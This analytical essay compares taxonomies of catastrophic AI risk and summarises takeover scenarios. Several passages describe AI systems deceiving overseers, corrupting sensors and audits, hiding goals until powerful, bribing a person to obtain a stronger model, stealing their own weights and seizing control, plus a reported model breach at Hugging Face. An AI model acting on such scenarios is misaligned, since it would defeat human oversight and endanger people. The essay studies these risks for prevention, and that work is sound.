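Incentives also affect how people build AI, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a better-documented example of this. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that if it was oversensitive, the car would look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who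 was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More skilled engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

To tell whether a risk is structural, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what would happen if one person behaved differently. If the level of risk would stay about the same, the cause lies in the structure. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than who set it off.

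On this view, remedies have to change the incentives of many people at once. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can do this through regulation and liability, though regulators often lack money and expertise. It is harder between countries because no authority stands above them. Governments have to agree on the problem and on what counts as a violation, and they need ways to detect and punish violations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that even rivals sometimes cooperate in this way, at least for a while.

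### Critch and Russell's decision tree

Critch and Russell begin their tree by asking whether any one institution is mainly responsible for the technology. If none is, they classify the case as diffusion of responsibility, as with the flash crash and the AI-run economy. They also imagine a free tool that predicts whether a person will be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, some of whom turn to theft because they cannot find work. Police use the same tool to decide whom to investigate, and each arrest then makes the next prediction worse.

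If one group is responsible, the next question is whether it expected the technology to affect society as a whole. If it did not, the case is classed as a bigger-than-expected impact. In one story, a chatbot that helps people with stress becomes so popular that more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. It often advises them to get some distance from their stressors, and whole groups of friends who receive this advice leave their jobs or universities together. Critch and Russell conclude that a system should behave more cautiously the more copies of it are running. A bot can safely send one person to Central Park for lunch, but a million copies giving the same advice would create a dangerous crowd.

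A group may also expect a large impact but wrongly believe it will be good. Critch and Russell call this type "worse than expected". In "wilful indifference", the group has reason to know about the harm and carries on because it does not care. The last two types, "criminal weaponisation" and "state weaponisation", cover deliberate harm and differ in who intends it.

One of their stories shows why the answers matter. A company sells software that helps governments negotiate treaties and settle disputes. The software learns to keep its users engaged, because the company treats engagement as a sign of good work. It settles small disputes to the officials' satisfaction, but the agreements it drafts become so complicated that governments cannot manage foreign affairs without it. Trade slowly declines and wars become more frequent.

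One company made the product, so responsibility is not diffuse. The company sold it to governments, so it must have expected a large impact, and it believed the impact would be good. The case therefore counts as "worse than expected". If employees had noticed the pattern and managers had ignored them because sales were rising, the same software and wars would count as wilful indifference. If a government had secretly altered the software to weaken its neighbours, the case would count as state weaponisation.

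The remedy depends on whether the company is well-meaning or indifferent. A well-meaning company needs a better measure of success than engagement, but an indifferent one will not look for such a measure unless forced to, so Critch and Russell call for outside scrutiny. They add that auditors can do little with software that nobody can interpret. In their story about indifference, an outside audit finds no fault for this reason, and the company goes on harming its users.

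The story is a good argument for sorting by institution, but the method has a practical weakness. Whether a failure was an honest mistake or indifference depends on what managers knew, which they have strong reasons to hide. Outsiders may therefore learn the right label only after the harm has occurred, when it can help them assign blame but not prevent the harm.

The tree also has no branch for an AI system with aims of its own. Critch and Russell discuss systems that deceive their users or resist being switched off, but in the "worse than expected" category. That category could therefore include both an AI that seized control of the world and an email assistant that makes people anxious.

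### From accountability to the intent to kill

Critch and Tsimerman filled this gap in 2025. They sort by intent to kill and count AI itself among the possible culprits, alongside states, other institutions and individuals. They interpret intent broadly, following the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who means to kill one person and also kills many others has murdered them all. If an attack meant for one country wiped out humanity, the extinction would therefore count as intentional even if the planners never wanted it.

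They illustrate each possibility with a story:

- **States:** countries hand their borders over to fleets of millions of drones with fixed rules for retaliation, and one violation sets off a worldwide war.
- **Institutions:** robotics companies that have become self-sufficient fight their own governments, and one of them releases a pathogen after vaccinating its staff.
- **Individuals:** small groups that want humanity to end rehearse their attack in realistic simulations.
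- **AI:** a social media system bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over a more capable AI, and the two systems take control.

The new scheme classifies cases by the killer, while the old one classified them mainly by the technology's creators. It also covers more kinds of killer, since in 2023 Critch and Russell divided deliberate harm only between criminals and states. But it merges all unintended cases into one category, so it no longer separates a company that made an honest mistake from one that ignored its own staff, although a regulator would treat them very differently.

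Intent is also an uncertain guide to prevention. In the drone story, human leaders want to stop the escalation but fear looking weak. Critch and Tsimerman classify the story as intentional killing by states, yet its fixed rules for retaliation work much like the railway timetables of 1914. A government that followed this label would look for murderous leaders rather than examine those rules and the rivalry behind them, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's approach would suggest.

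Intent is even harder to apply to machines. At the end of the AI story, the ruling systems harvest the remaining humans as raw material for new machines. In the story of unintended extinction, machines replace farmland with solar panels and people starve. Critch and Tsimerman class only the harvesting as intentional, but in both stories the machines take something people need to stay alive because they have a more profitable use for it.

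### Four sources and four areas

Hendrycks and colleagues use a simpler scheme with four sources of risk. Malicious use is intentional. An AI race is structural, because competition pushes companies and countries to release unsafe systems or hand control to them. Organisational risks are accidental and arise from the complexity of AI and the organisations that build it. Rogue AIs are an internal source, because the danger comes from the system's own goals.

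*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, also sorts risks into four groups: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Each group contains risks that call for similar safeguards. Misuse and misalignment differ in who has bad intent, which is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake is harm that the AI could not foresee, as when a system running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The test for structural risks is much the same as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's: changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented the harm.

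"Knowingly" is used unusually broadly here. A system "knows" the reason for a harm if the reason is present in the system or its training. A lending model that rejects more minority applicants because of a learned bias is therefore misaligned, though few people would call it an adversary. A chatbot that jokes about death without knowing the user is at a funeral has only made a mistake.

The two schemes look alike but classify some real cases differently. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how researchers at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of a reward during training, so that a model meant to write uplifting text learned overnight to write hateful and sexually explicit text. They treat this as an organisational accident, and their remedy is a stronger safety culture. Under the definition used by Shah and colleagues, it counts as misalignment because the fault lay in the training process.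 The natural remedy is then better oversight of training, though a sensible company would want both remedies.

They also disagree about how much accidents matter. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely. They acknowledge that this is partly because they set a very high bar for severe harm. Hendrycks and colleagues are less reassured, pointing out that nuclear reactors still fail even though engineers understand them far better than anyone understands AI. They also note that the people in charge faced little competitive pressure when the Chernobyl reactor exploded and the Challenger space shuttle broke apart in 1986.

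These disasters count against the idea that competition explains everything, but they do not refute Shah and colleagues' argument, because neither came close to threatening civilisation. Ending the AI race would give developers more time but would not guarantee that they used it well.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a failure to stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because these often need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create alone. That is a reasonable division of labour for a company, but a company could carry out the whole plan and still leave in place what Hendrycks and colleagues see as the main danger.

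Shah and colleagues also leave out an important case, that of an executive who uses the company's own model to seize power. They define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent, so this case would fit neither definition. They do not claim that their four areas cover every case.

### Who could prevent each type

The table below matches the schemes and shows who could act. The matches are approximate because the schemes have different purposes. The remedies in the last row come from Hendrycks et al. and Shah et al.

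| Type | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Who could prevent it | Main means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | AI race | Structural risks | Governments acting together | Treaties, shared rules and worldwide monitoring |
| Bigger than expected | Organisational risks | Mistakes, in part | The developer | Gradual release, limits on a system's impact, better security |
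| Worse than expected | Organisational risks or rogue AIs | Misalignment or mistakes | The developer | Testing, better training objectives, checks on whether users benefit |
| Wilful indifference | AI race or organisational risks | No clear match | Legislators, regulators and courts | Liability, licensing and outside audits |
| Criminal weaponisation | Malicious use | Misuse | Developers | Restricted access, customer checks, protection against theft |
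| State weaponisation | Malicious use or AI race | Misuse or structural risks | States | Treaties and human control over weapons |
| Killing by AI (Critch and Tsimerman) | Rogue AIs | Misalignment | Developers, backed by governments | Alignment research, monitoring and a shared off-switch |

Liability is suited to cases in which a developer could have prevented the harm but had little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest strict liability, under which a company pays for the damage its AI causes even if nobody proves negligence. Companies would then buy insurance, and their prices would reflect more of the risk. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability deters a billion-dollar accident much better than a catastrophe that causes damage worth many times the company's assets, and it couldn't be enforced after human extinction.

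Licensing avoids this problem because it applies before any harm occurs. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to present positive evidence that a system is safe before they may train or release it, which would amount to a licence. Licensing would also stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones, if the regulator has enough expertise of its own.

Internal safety practices matter most when a developer wants to operate safely but can make mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a chief risk officer, an audit team that reports directly to the board, outside testers who try to make the system misbehave, and gradual release. They also suggest having at least 30% of a company's research scientists work on safety. When they wrote, researchers were publishing about fifty papers on AI capabilities for each one on safety.

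A story in the paper shows how easily such measures fail. A company hires a chief risk officer only because the law requires it, and gives the officer no power to stop anything. The officer warns that the next model could help hackers, but gives in when the other executives point out that competitors do even less. After a hacker misuses the model in an attack that nearly succeeds, the officer asks for a delay, loses the argument and resigns, but cannot warn the public because of a non-disparagement agreement. Terrorists later use a more powerful model to steal government secrets.

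Developers can guard against criminals by keeping a dangerous model on their own servers, checking who its customers are and watching for suspicious use. Shah and colleagues stress security because anyone who steals the model's weights can often remove its safeguards with a little more training. Critch and Russell hoped that cryptography might help by scrambling a program so that nobody could separate the useful part from its safety filter, but they conceded that the known methods were too inefficient to be practical.

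States are the hardest case because the state that would have to enforce a rule is also the one that might break it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose verified treaties and a firm commitment that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons. They also want the United States, the United Kingdom, China and others to build a shared switch that could shut down AI systems worldwide. Critch and Russell suggest that AI could help countries negotiate peace, though they call this a long shot. The proposal also fits awkwardly with their own story about mediation, in which software of this kind causes wars.

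### The quarrel over "accident" and "misuse"

Some researchers think the old division into accident and misuse is itself harmful. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that both words misrepresent existential risk ("x-risk"). "Accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the event, which excuses developers who ignored an obvious danger. "Misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world, and hardly anyone does. Krueger expects the typical culprit to be a fairly ordinary person who accepts some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, much like climate change.

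Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind work, replied that calling something an "accident" can be a very effective way to assign blame. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft accidents and still hold Boeing responsible. Shah thought the term "structural" was more likely to excuse everyone, because it implies that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that talk of accidents would make people think developers only needed to be more careful, even though incentives would keep pushing them to be less careful.

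Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended the division because a simple pair of terms helps him explain to people new to the subject that an AI might kill everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on. In his experience, newcomers assume that somebody would have to want that outcome, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise.

Part of this disagreement is about what "accident" means, and lawyers distinguish degrees of fault more finely. A comment under the post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five: intending a harm, knowing that it will follow as a side effect, knowing that it might follow, failing to foresee it when one should have, and having no reason to expect it. Krueger's typical developer fits the third, recklessness. The term implies serious blame but not that the developer wanted a disaster, so it answers both Krueger's objection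 and Shah's. Critch and Russell's category of wilful indifference largely overlaps with it.

People still disagree about whether it helps to hold one developer responsible. If rivals would take the same risk, punishing one company after the fact changes little. But a penalty that every company expects in advance makes recklessness less profitable for all. Liability law can therefore be a structural remedy even though it works by blaming individual companies, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recognised when they listed it among the ways to change incentives.

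### Cases that fit two types

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* recommends treating structure as a way of looking at any risk instead of as a separate category. Incentives play some part in almost every case, so on this view it makes little sense to ask what share of existential risk is structural, as Krueger does. It is better to ask how far a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk.

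The Uber crash supports this advice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it to show the power of structure, but one engineer who insisted on leaving the emergency brake on could probably have saved the victim. By Shah and colleagues' definition, the crash would then not be structural. Both views are reasonable because they concern different things. Even if an engineer had prevented that crash, Uber and its competitors would still have been under pressure to take similar risks.

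OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is just as hard to classify. Shah and colleagues would probably call it misalignment if the model acted against its developer's wishes. Hendrycks and colleagues could call it organisational, because the company had not run its monitoring tools. In Critch and Russell's tree, it looks like a bigger impact than expected. Each label points to a different missing safeguard, so investigators who stopped at the first label that fitted would have overlooked the other safeguards.

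Some cases combine human malice with a failure of control. Suppose a would-be dictator builds a powerful AI and it turns on its maker. Rob Bensinger, another participant in the discussion of Krueger's post, would call this an accident, because the dictator's plans make no difference once the AI ignores them. He is right about how the catastrophe would unfold, but restricting the dictator's access to AI would still have prevented it. Shah and colleagues consider the reverse case, in which a misaligned AI recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights. They recommend combining the safeguards against misuse with those against misalignment.

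Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reduce the overlap by separating causes from conditions that make them worse. They keep misuse, misalignment and systemic risks as causes, with systemic risks defined as those that emerge as AI becomes part of economies and political systems. Competition, accidents, corporate indifference and failures to coordinate become "amplifiers" that can raise the risk from any of the three. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a race leads a company to save money on security, someone leaks its model and a criminal uses it. Under Grey and Segerie's scheme, the criminal's misuse is the cause, and the race and the poor security are amplifiers. The drawback is that amplifiers can look secondary, although slowing the race might prevent many more such crimes than catching one criminal would.

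Safeguards can be hard to combine because a remedy for one type of catastrophe can make another worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current methods of aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since an AI that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a malicious user. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this side effect. For current methods, they recommend additional protection through systems that are harder to manipulate, controls that limit what an AI can do and, especially, good governance.

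## Sorting by the goals the systems pursue

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's warning about malicious users shows how much depends on what a powerful system is trying to do and for whom. Once nobody could stop such a system, its goals would determine whether people lived in comfort, lost all influence or died. Capability tests, which measure what a system could do, don't show which of these would happen. Neither does studying its developer, though that may show why people would release the system too early.

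Small errors in a goal also matter more as systems become more powerful. A spam filter with a slightly wrong goal only loses a few emails. In a 2014 essay for IEET, a think tank that studies emerging technologies, John Danaher explained Bostrom's argument that if a superintelligence had a decisive strategic advantage, one minor mistake in specifying its goals could cause a catastrophe. Its programmers could make such a mistake by failing to foresee an implication of a goal.

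Engineers can also use the type of error to decide what to repair. If training rewards the wrong thing, they can change the reward. If the system has learned a goal that nobody rewarded, a better reward may not help, and they need a way to find out what it has learned.

### Early schemes

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a failure "malignant" if it leads to existential catastrophe. The reference page *Malignant AI failure mode* lists his three types. In perverse instantiation, an AI achieves its goal in a way its programmers did not intend, like the machine in Turchin and Denkenberger's grid that fills the universe with smiley faces. In infrastructure profusion, an AI turns much of the accessible universe into equipment that serves its goal. In mind crime, an AI mistreats computational processes that matter morally, such as simulated people who can suffer.

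Even a modest goal could lead to infrastructure profusion. *Superintelligence 12* (2014), Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it can always become a little more certain that there are ten, and by its own standards that is better than stopping. The argument assumes that the AI maximises its chance of success. An AI that needed only 99% certainty would have no reason to continue once it reached that level.

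Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorts the ways an AI can become dangerous into eight pathways, based on the cause and on whether it happens before or after the AI's release. The table below has one of his examples for each.

| | On purpose | By mistake | From the environment | By itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | A saboteur trains it on unsafe data | Its designers give it goals that conflict with human values | Researchers extract it from an alien signal | It improves itself and begins to pursue its own goals |
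| After release | A hacker reverses its goal, so that it causes cancer instead of curing it | It carries out a badly thought-out command | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps it friendly | It passes every test for years and then takes over |

*The AI risk repository* (2024) used this scheme as the starting point for its classification of causes because the scheme was simple, comprehensive and widely cited. Yampolskiy concedes that the timing is blurred for a system that keeps improving itself. A bigger drawback is that the "by mistake" column combines outer and inner misalignment, which need different fixes. Later authors made this difference central to their schemes.

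### Seven takeover stories

By 2021 researchers had written many accounts of AI takeover, and it was hard to see how they differed. Clarke and Martin (2021) compared seven of them, defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future and have goals undesirable by human standards. Three properties are enough to tell the accounts apart: whether AI abilities jump, whether one system takes over or many do, and whether the misalignment is outer or inner.

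Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote three of the stories, two in *What failure looks like* (2019) and one in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). Andrew Critch wrote two more in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The sixth is by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and the "brain in a box" is the classic scenario from Bostrom's book.

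| Story | Speed | Systems | Misalignment | Goal | When people lose control for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | Outer or inner | Maximum production, or something arbitrary | Once the AI has made itself superintelligent |
| Flash Economy (Critch) | Fast | Many | Outer | Production and trade, each in its own industry | By the second year, when its factories are too well defended |
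| Easy measures (*What failure looks like*, part 1) | Slow | Many | Outer | Good figures, such as fewer reported crimes | At no definite moment |
| Good appearances (*Another (outer) alignment failure story*) | Slow | Many | Outer | A world that looks good to human judges | When the systems can take over the sensors unnoticed |
| Production Web (Critch) | Slow | Many | Outer | Maximum output | When people depend on the companies and cannot stop them |
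| Influence-seekers (*What failure looks like*, part 2) | Slow | Many | Inner | Something arbitrary, such as avoiding shutdown | During a crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack |
| Slow start, one winner (Kokotajlo) | Slow | One | Outer or inner | Varies | When one AI can defeat all opposition |

In the brain-in-a-box story, a single system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. Clarke and Martin doubt that the type of misalignment would matter much in practice here, because either version of the AI would seek power and be able to seize it. The one difference they suggest is that people might be able to bargain with an outer-misaligned AI early on, since they could understand its goal and threaten it. They credit Ngo with the point that such an AI would probably know very well what people wanted and pursue something else, rather than destroy the world through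 a misunderstanding.

If an AI's abilities jump fast enough, it still matters enormously whether its goal is good, but the specific way a goal is bad hardly affects what happens. Turchin and Denkenberger's young systems raised a similar difficulty for sorting by objective.

The Flash Economy is also fast, but several systems share the breakthrough. A company releases free software for building automated organisations that negotiate deals by email and take a cut in digital currency. Within five months, these organisations have business arrangements with almost every major company. Some run anonymous news sites that leak true information at moments that suit them. One builds free solar-powered homes, at a rate of 100,000 a day by the end of the first year, and people are delighted. Three of the organisations then cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, and divide the planet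 and the space above it into three sectors to avoid fighting one another. By the time people see the danger, they can no longer stop the factories, which gradually use up what humans need to survive.

In Kokotajlo's story, many systems with different degrees of misalignment work throughout the economy, and each has some reason to obey the rules. One of them then buys more computing hardware and invests more in improving itself. Without any sudden jump, it becomes strong enough to defeat everybody else, after which the goals of its rivals make little difference.

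### The sensory window

Goals matter most in the four slow stories in which many systems share control. To rank these stories, Clarke and Martin treat outer misalignment as a matter of degree. They describe a training objective as a "sensory window" through which a system views the world. The window might consist of a huge set of camera feeds, human feedback, and figures such as unemployment and approval ratings. Training selects systems that make the view look good. The easiest way to do that is often to improve the world if the window is wide and clear, but if it is small, a system can improve the visible part and neglect the rest.

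**Easy measures.** The first part of *What failure looks like* describes the scenario that gives people the most time to intervene. Christiano distinguishes goals that people can measure quickly from goals that they can't. Trial and error can find the message most likely to make Bob vote for Alice, but it can't show Bob whether electing Alice would help create the society he wants. Machine learning widens this gap. Police systems drive down complaints, eventually by hiding failures and intimidating citizens. Investors grow rich on paper, while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world. People correct such problems for a while, but the corrections become too complicated, so they hand that job to machines with similar goals.

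People do become richer for a time, and any country that slows down falls behind, so people may never all agree that things have gone wrong. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano compared delegating to AI in this way to hiring 100 billion new employees. Eventually almost everyone active in the world, including the machines, opposes going back.

Clarke and Martin see perhaps an even chance that the systems leave some humans alone, though mostly without power, because so much is measured that killing everyone would be hard to hide. They expect fewer warning shots than in the other outer-misaligned stories, so people could keep deploying the systems without exceptional competitive pressure.

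**Good appearances.** In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the systems try to make the world look good to human judges who have help from AI. A boom in automated factories, finance and weapons moves too fast for people to follow, so they judge the machines by results. Early on, an automated financial adviser puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt the messages coming out of it. People respond sensibly by penalising frauds discovered later, auditing the auditors and adding cameras and satellites.

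The repairs work, and people come to depend on sensors that machines design, build and maintain. Automated watchdogs still raise alarms, but nobody can tell which are real. Eventually, machines seize the data centres, permanently replace the training data with images of perfect news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Clarke and Martin infer that survivors are much less likely here, because this window is easier to fool. The point of no return also comes earlier, since less capable systems could take control without it showing. Training fails to penalize more kinds of accident, so warning shots are more likely or more severe. Competitive pressure must therefore be somewhat stronger, or AI progress somewhat faster, to explain why people do not fix the problem in time.

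**Production Web.** In Critch's story, which he later retold with Russell, the systems maximise a crude goal such as output, without regard for human approval. Software that advises managers eventually replaces them, and the automated companies trade among themselves until they no longer need anyone else. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Antitrust law offers no remedy because its test is whether consumers benefit, and consumers are getting cheap goods. Finally the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

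Clarke and Martin think extinction is the only likely ending, because keeping people alive eventually gets in the way of production. The systems can start using up vital resources as soon as nobody can stop them, without having to deceive their overseers first, so the point of no return comes even earlier. Warnings are more frequent or more severe, so people would ignore them only under even stronger competitive pressure.

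Critch retells his story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that automate to keep up, and the ending stays the same. He concludes that giving each system better goals and reducing the pressure to compete are both valuable, and arguably both necessary.

**Influence-seekers.** The second part of *What failure looks like* describes systems that seek influence rather than the measures people chose. Training tests a vast number of strategies and keeps whatever scores well. A system that wants influence will score well, because good performance is how it gets more trust and resources. Christiano thinks such systems could plausibly arise by default, since influence is useful for many different goals and the intended goal is a narrow target. He sees some hope in the fact that training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goal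 before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

Influence-seeking systems make themselves useful until society can no longer recover from many of them failing at once. A war or natural disaster then sets off a few failures, which spread. From that point the systems gain more by preparing for the aftermath than by cooperating. There may be no visible disaster, and generals might instead give an order one day and find that nobody carries it out.

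Clarke and Martin place the point of no return earlier for systems with arbitrary goals than in any of the slow outer-misaligned stories, because these systems do not have to keep anything looking good and only need to prevent people from taking back control. If they happen to have similar goals or cooperate well, they could do this when each is weaker. Human survival is a matter of luck, because nothing in an arbitrary goal protects people.

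### Whether worse goals give more warning

The worst goals will not necessarily be discovered first. A warning shot requires a system to misbehave while it is still weak and someone to notice, and a bad goal does not guarantee either.

People would most easily notice the failure in the Production Web. A company that maximises output might poison a river, and the people who live beside it would see the dead fish whether or not the training objective included the river. In the good-appearances story, people watch the world through the same sensors that the systems learn to satisfy, so they are likely to miss any failure that the training process misses. An objective that measures only a small part of the world gives more warning only as long as people can observe the rest some other way.

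Early misbehaviour depends on how far ahead a system can plan. Clarke and Martin acknowledge that they assume developers will release systems that cannot yet predict that accidents would get them shut down. They find this plausible because companies want to start making money as soon as possible. If the assumption were false, they argue, the factory and its auditor would both realise that people would probably discover their collusion, and both would wait. Most advanced systems might then begin to deceive their operators almost immediately after release.

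The influence-seekers break the pattern because their goals are the furthest from what people want, yet they have the strongest motive to behave well until they are powerful. Christiano expects a few early failures, such as an automated company that takes the money and runs, but he warns that if people deal promptly with small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one that shocks them into action. Clarke and Martin's 2021 follow-up instead has this scenario build through escalating disasters. Either course is possible with the same goals. The amount of warning depends at least as much on the systems' foresight, which is a capability, as on what they want.

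Tests before release may also miss both kinds of misalignment, which then appear only in use. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, describes how this can happen. Developers may reward a slightly wrong goal that their tests cannot distinguish from the right one, or a system may learn an unrelated goal and still behave well in every situation the tests cover.

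A long period without accidents is therefore hard to interpret, because it fits both the easy-measures story, which has the mildest misalignment, and influence-seeking systems that are waiting. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows that an advanced system can still misbehave visibly, but it is weak evidence that later systems will do the same.

Warning shots can also do lasting damage. Clarke and Martin mention AI advisers that mislead politicians and autonomous weapons that malfunction. Such events might teach people to be careful, but they might also destroy the trust and institutions needed for a careful response.

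### What has to go wrong

In their follow-up, Clarke and Martin ask what each story needs besides a bad goal. Fast stories assume an extraordinary leap in technology, after which nobody has time to react. Slow stories don't need the leap, but they need a reason why people keep deploying dangerous systems for years. The table summarises the stories' assumptions. A "patch" is a small fix, such as a new sensor or a change to the reward.

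| Story | Human decisions | Pressure to deploy | How well patches work | Power needed for takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Build it and perhaps release it | Hardly matters after release | Irrelevant, as there is no time | Enough to win from almost nothing |
| Flash Economy | Build it and share the breakthrough | Enough for a first release | Perhaps well, but there is little time | Enough to win from a strong position |
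| Easy measures | Automate widely and neglect warning signs | Quite strong | Moderately | None, since people hand over control |
| Good appearances | The same, and respond poorly to small disasters | Somewhat strong, with real efforts to fix errors | Less well | Enough to win from a strong position |
| Production Web | The same, with little oversight | Very strong, with little effort to fix errors | For a while | Enough to win from a strong position |
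| Influence-seekers | Carry on through escalating disasters | Strong | Poorly | Enough to win after a crisis |
| Slow start, one winner | Concentrate research in one project | A race for military or economic dominance | Not well enough to align the leading AI in time | Enough to defeat rival AIs as well |

Clarke and Martin consider a story less plausible if it requires people to make many separate mistakes. The brain-in-a-box story is more plausible by this standard because a single decision may be enough, but it requires an AI that can defeat the world without first building up power. The slow stories could happen with less capable AI, but they require more human mistakes.

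The two posts disagree about how much competitive pressure the good-appearances story needs. The first concludes that it needs more than the easy-measures story, because people have more warnings to ignore. The follow-up concludes that it needs less, because people put more effort into repairs. Both conclusions make sense if "competitive pressure" covers two things, a company's incentive to keep deploying and its incentive to skimp on fixes. The companies in this story could be under intense pressure to deploy and still pay for every new camera needed for a fix.

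Clarke and Martin call the extent to which patches work the "hackability" of alignment. If patches always work, developers end up with safe systems. If they never work, accidents continue and people may stop building such systems until they have a real solution. In slow stories, the most dangerous case is the middle one, where patches work on weaker systems but fail on stronger ones, because each success encourages people to hand over more decisions. In 2021 Clarke and Martin thought that training AI to satisfy human judges was leading towards this middle case. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is at least compatible with their view, since it patched its controls after the Hugging Face breach and then released Astra.

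To judge whether people would stop if patches kept failing, Clarke and Martin compare two precedents. After 1945, countries refrained from using nuclear weapons even in wars where they might have offered an advantage. The danger was clear from past use, and retaliation would have followed quickly. Climate change is the discouraging precedent, because scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus by the 1980s, but emissions continued because they were profitable and the harm fell on others. AI resembles nuclear weapons if accidents are sudden and plainly hurt whoever caused them. The easy-measures story looks much more like climate change, because the benefits arrive first and people can argue for years about whether anything is wrong.

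Clarke and Martin also produce new stories by changing one assumption at a time. A narrow AI might take over through one exceptional skill, such as manipulation, if society is vulnerable to it. In "automated war", AI systems run each country's defences. They pursue their operators' goals well, but they are bad at predicting one another and at judging their own chances of winning, and they commit in advance to wars that nobody can call off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out more generally that people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI gains it. The three variables were enough to separate the seven takeover stories, but they would not cover a catastrophe of this kind.

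### DeepMind's causes and paths

A year after Clarke and Martin, DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022) reviewed existing threat models and sorted them by what goes wrong in training and by how this leads to an existential catastrophe.

The first possible cause is specification gaming, in which the AI receives bad feedback on its actual training data. The review calls feedback good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI competently pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike those in training. An AI that breaks down in such situations does not count. These categories roughly match outer and inner misalignment, but they are easier to apply because they refer to the training data instead of what a system "really" wants.

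The review points out that, oddly, the definition classifies a failure as specification gaming if even one piece of feedback among millions was bad, whether or not it made a difference. Feedback also counts as good if it rewards a correct answer from an AI that is hiding hostile intentions, so flawless feedback does not guarantee a safe system.

A catastrophe can follow one of two paths. In misaligned power-seeking, an AI with an unintended goal seeks power because power helps it achieve that goal. In the interaction of multiple systems, people depend heavily on, and cannot easily stop using, many systems that interact in complicated ways. According to the review, any realistic case would probably involve several systems, so their number does not determine which path a catastrophe follows.

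Most of the models were similar, and five of them, including Christiano's influence-seekers, combine both causes and lead to power-seeking. Clarke and Martin had treated the influence-seekers as a purely inner failure. Christiano's account supports classifying them under both causes, because he sees no clear line between a system whose measure has broken down and one that never pursued the measure. The review also found that nobody had described a catastrophe in which misgeneralised goals cause harm through the interaction of many systems.

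The DeepMind team then asked which path would be most likely if misaligned AI did cause an existential catastrophe. In their answer, developers use human feedback to refine large neural networks much like those of 2022. One of these networks learns an unintended goal, mostly through misgeneralisation, and plans how to achieve it. It hides this from its developers, who have trouble understanding its internal workings, and important people fail to understand the warning shots. The closest existing account was by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who argued in 2022 that the most straightforward way of building advanced AI would probably lead to a loss of control unless developers took specific countermeasures. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) still includes her argument in its review of the main threat models.

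Agreement among threat models is only modest evidence, since the people who write them read and build on one another's work. A later note under the review endorses its scheme but expresses doubt that language models will become goal-directed enough for the deception it describes. That depends on whether such systems have stable goals at all. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* (2023) objects that the two technical causes are too coarse to represent some of the threat models properly.

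### The same system in human hands

The DeepMind review leaves out catastrophes that result mainly from people's decisions about how to use AI. It defines alignment by the designers' intentions, so an AI that a dictator designs for conquest is aligned if it pursues conquest as intended. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes another usage, common among researchers who want to avoid AI takeover, in which a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The dictator's AI is misaligned in this sense, but someone has to decide which effects are undesirable. Yampolskiy pointed out in 2015 that an AI that correctly enforced the law of the Islamic State would seem malevolent in the West, as would one that enforced liberal democracy to the Islamic State.

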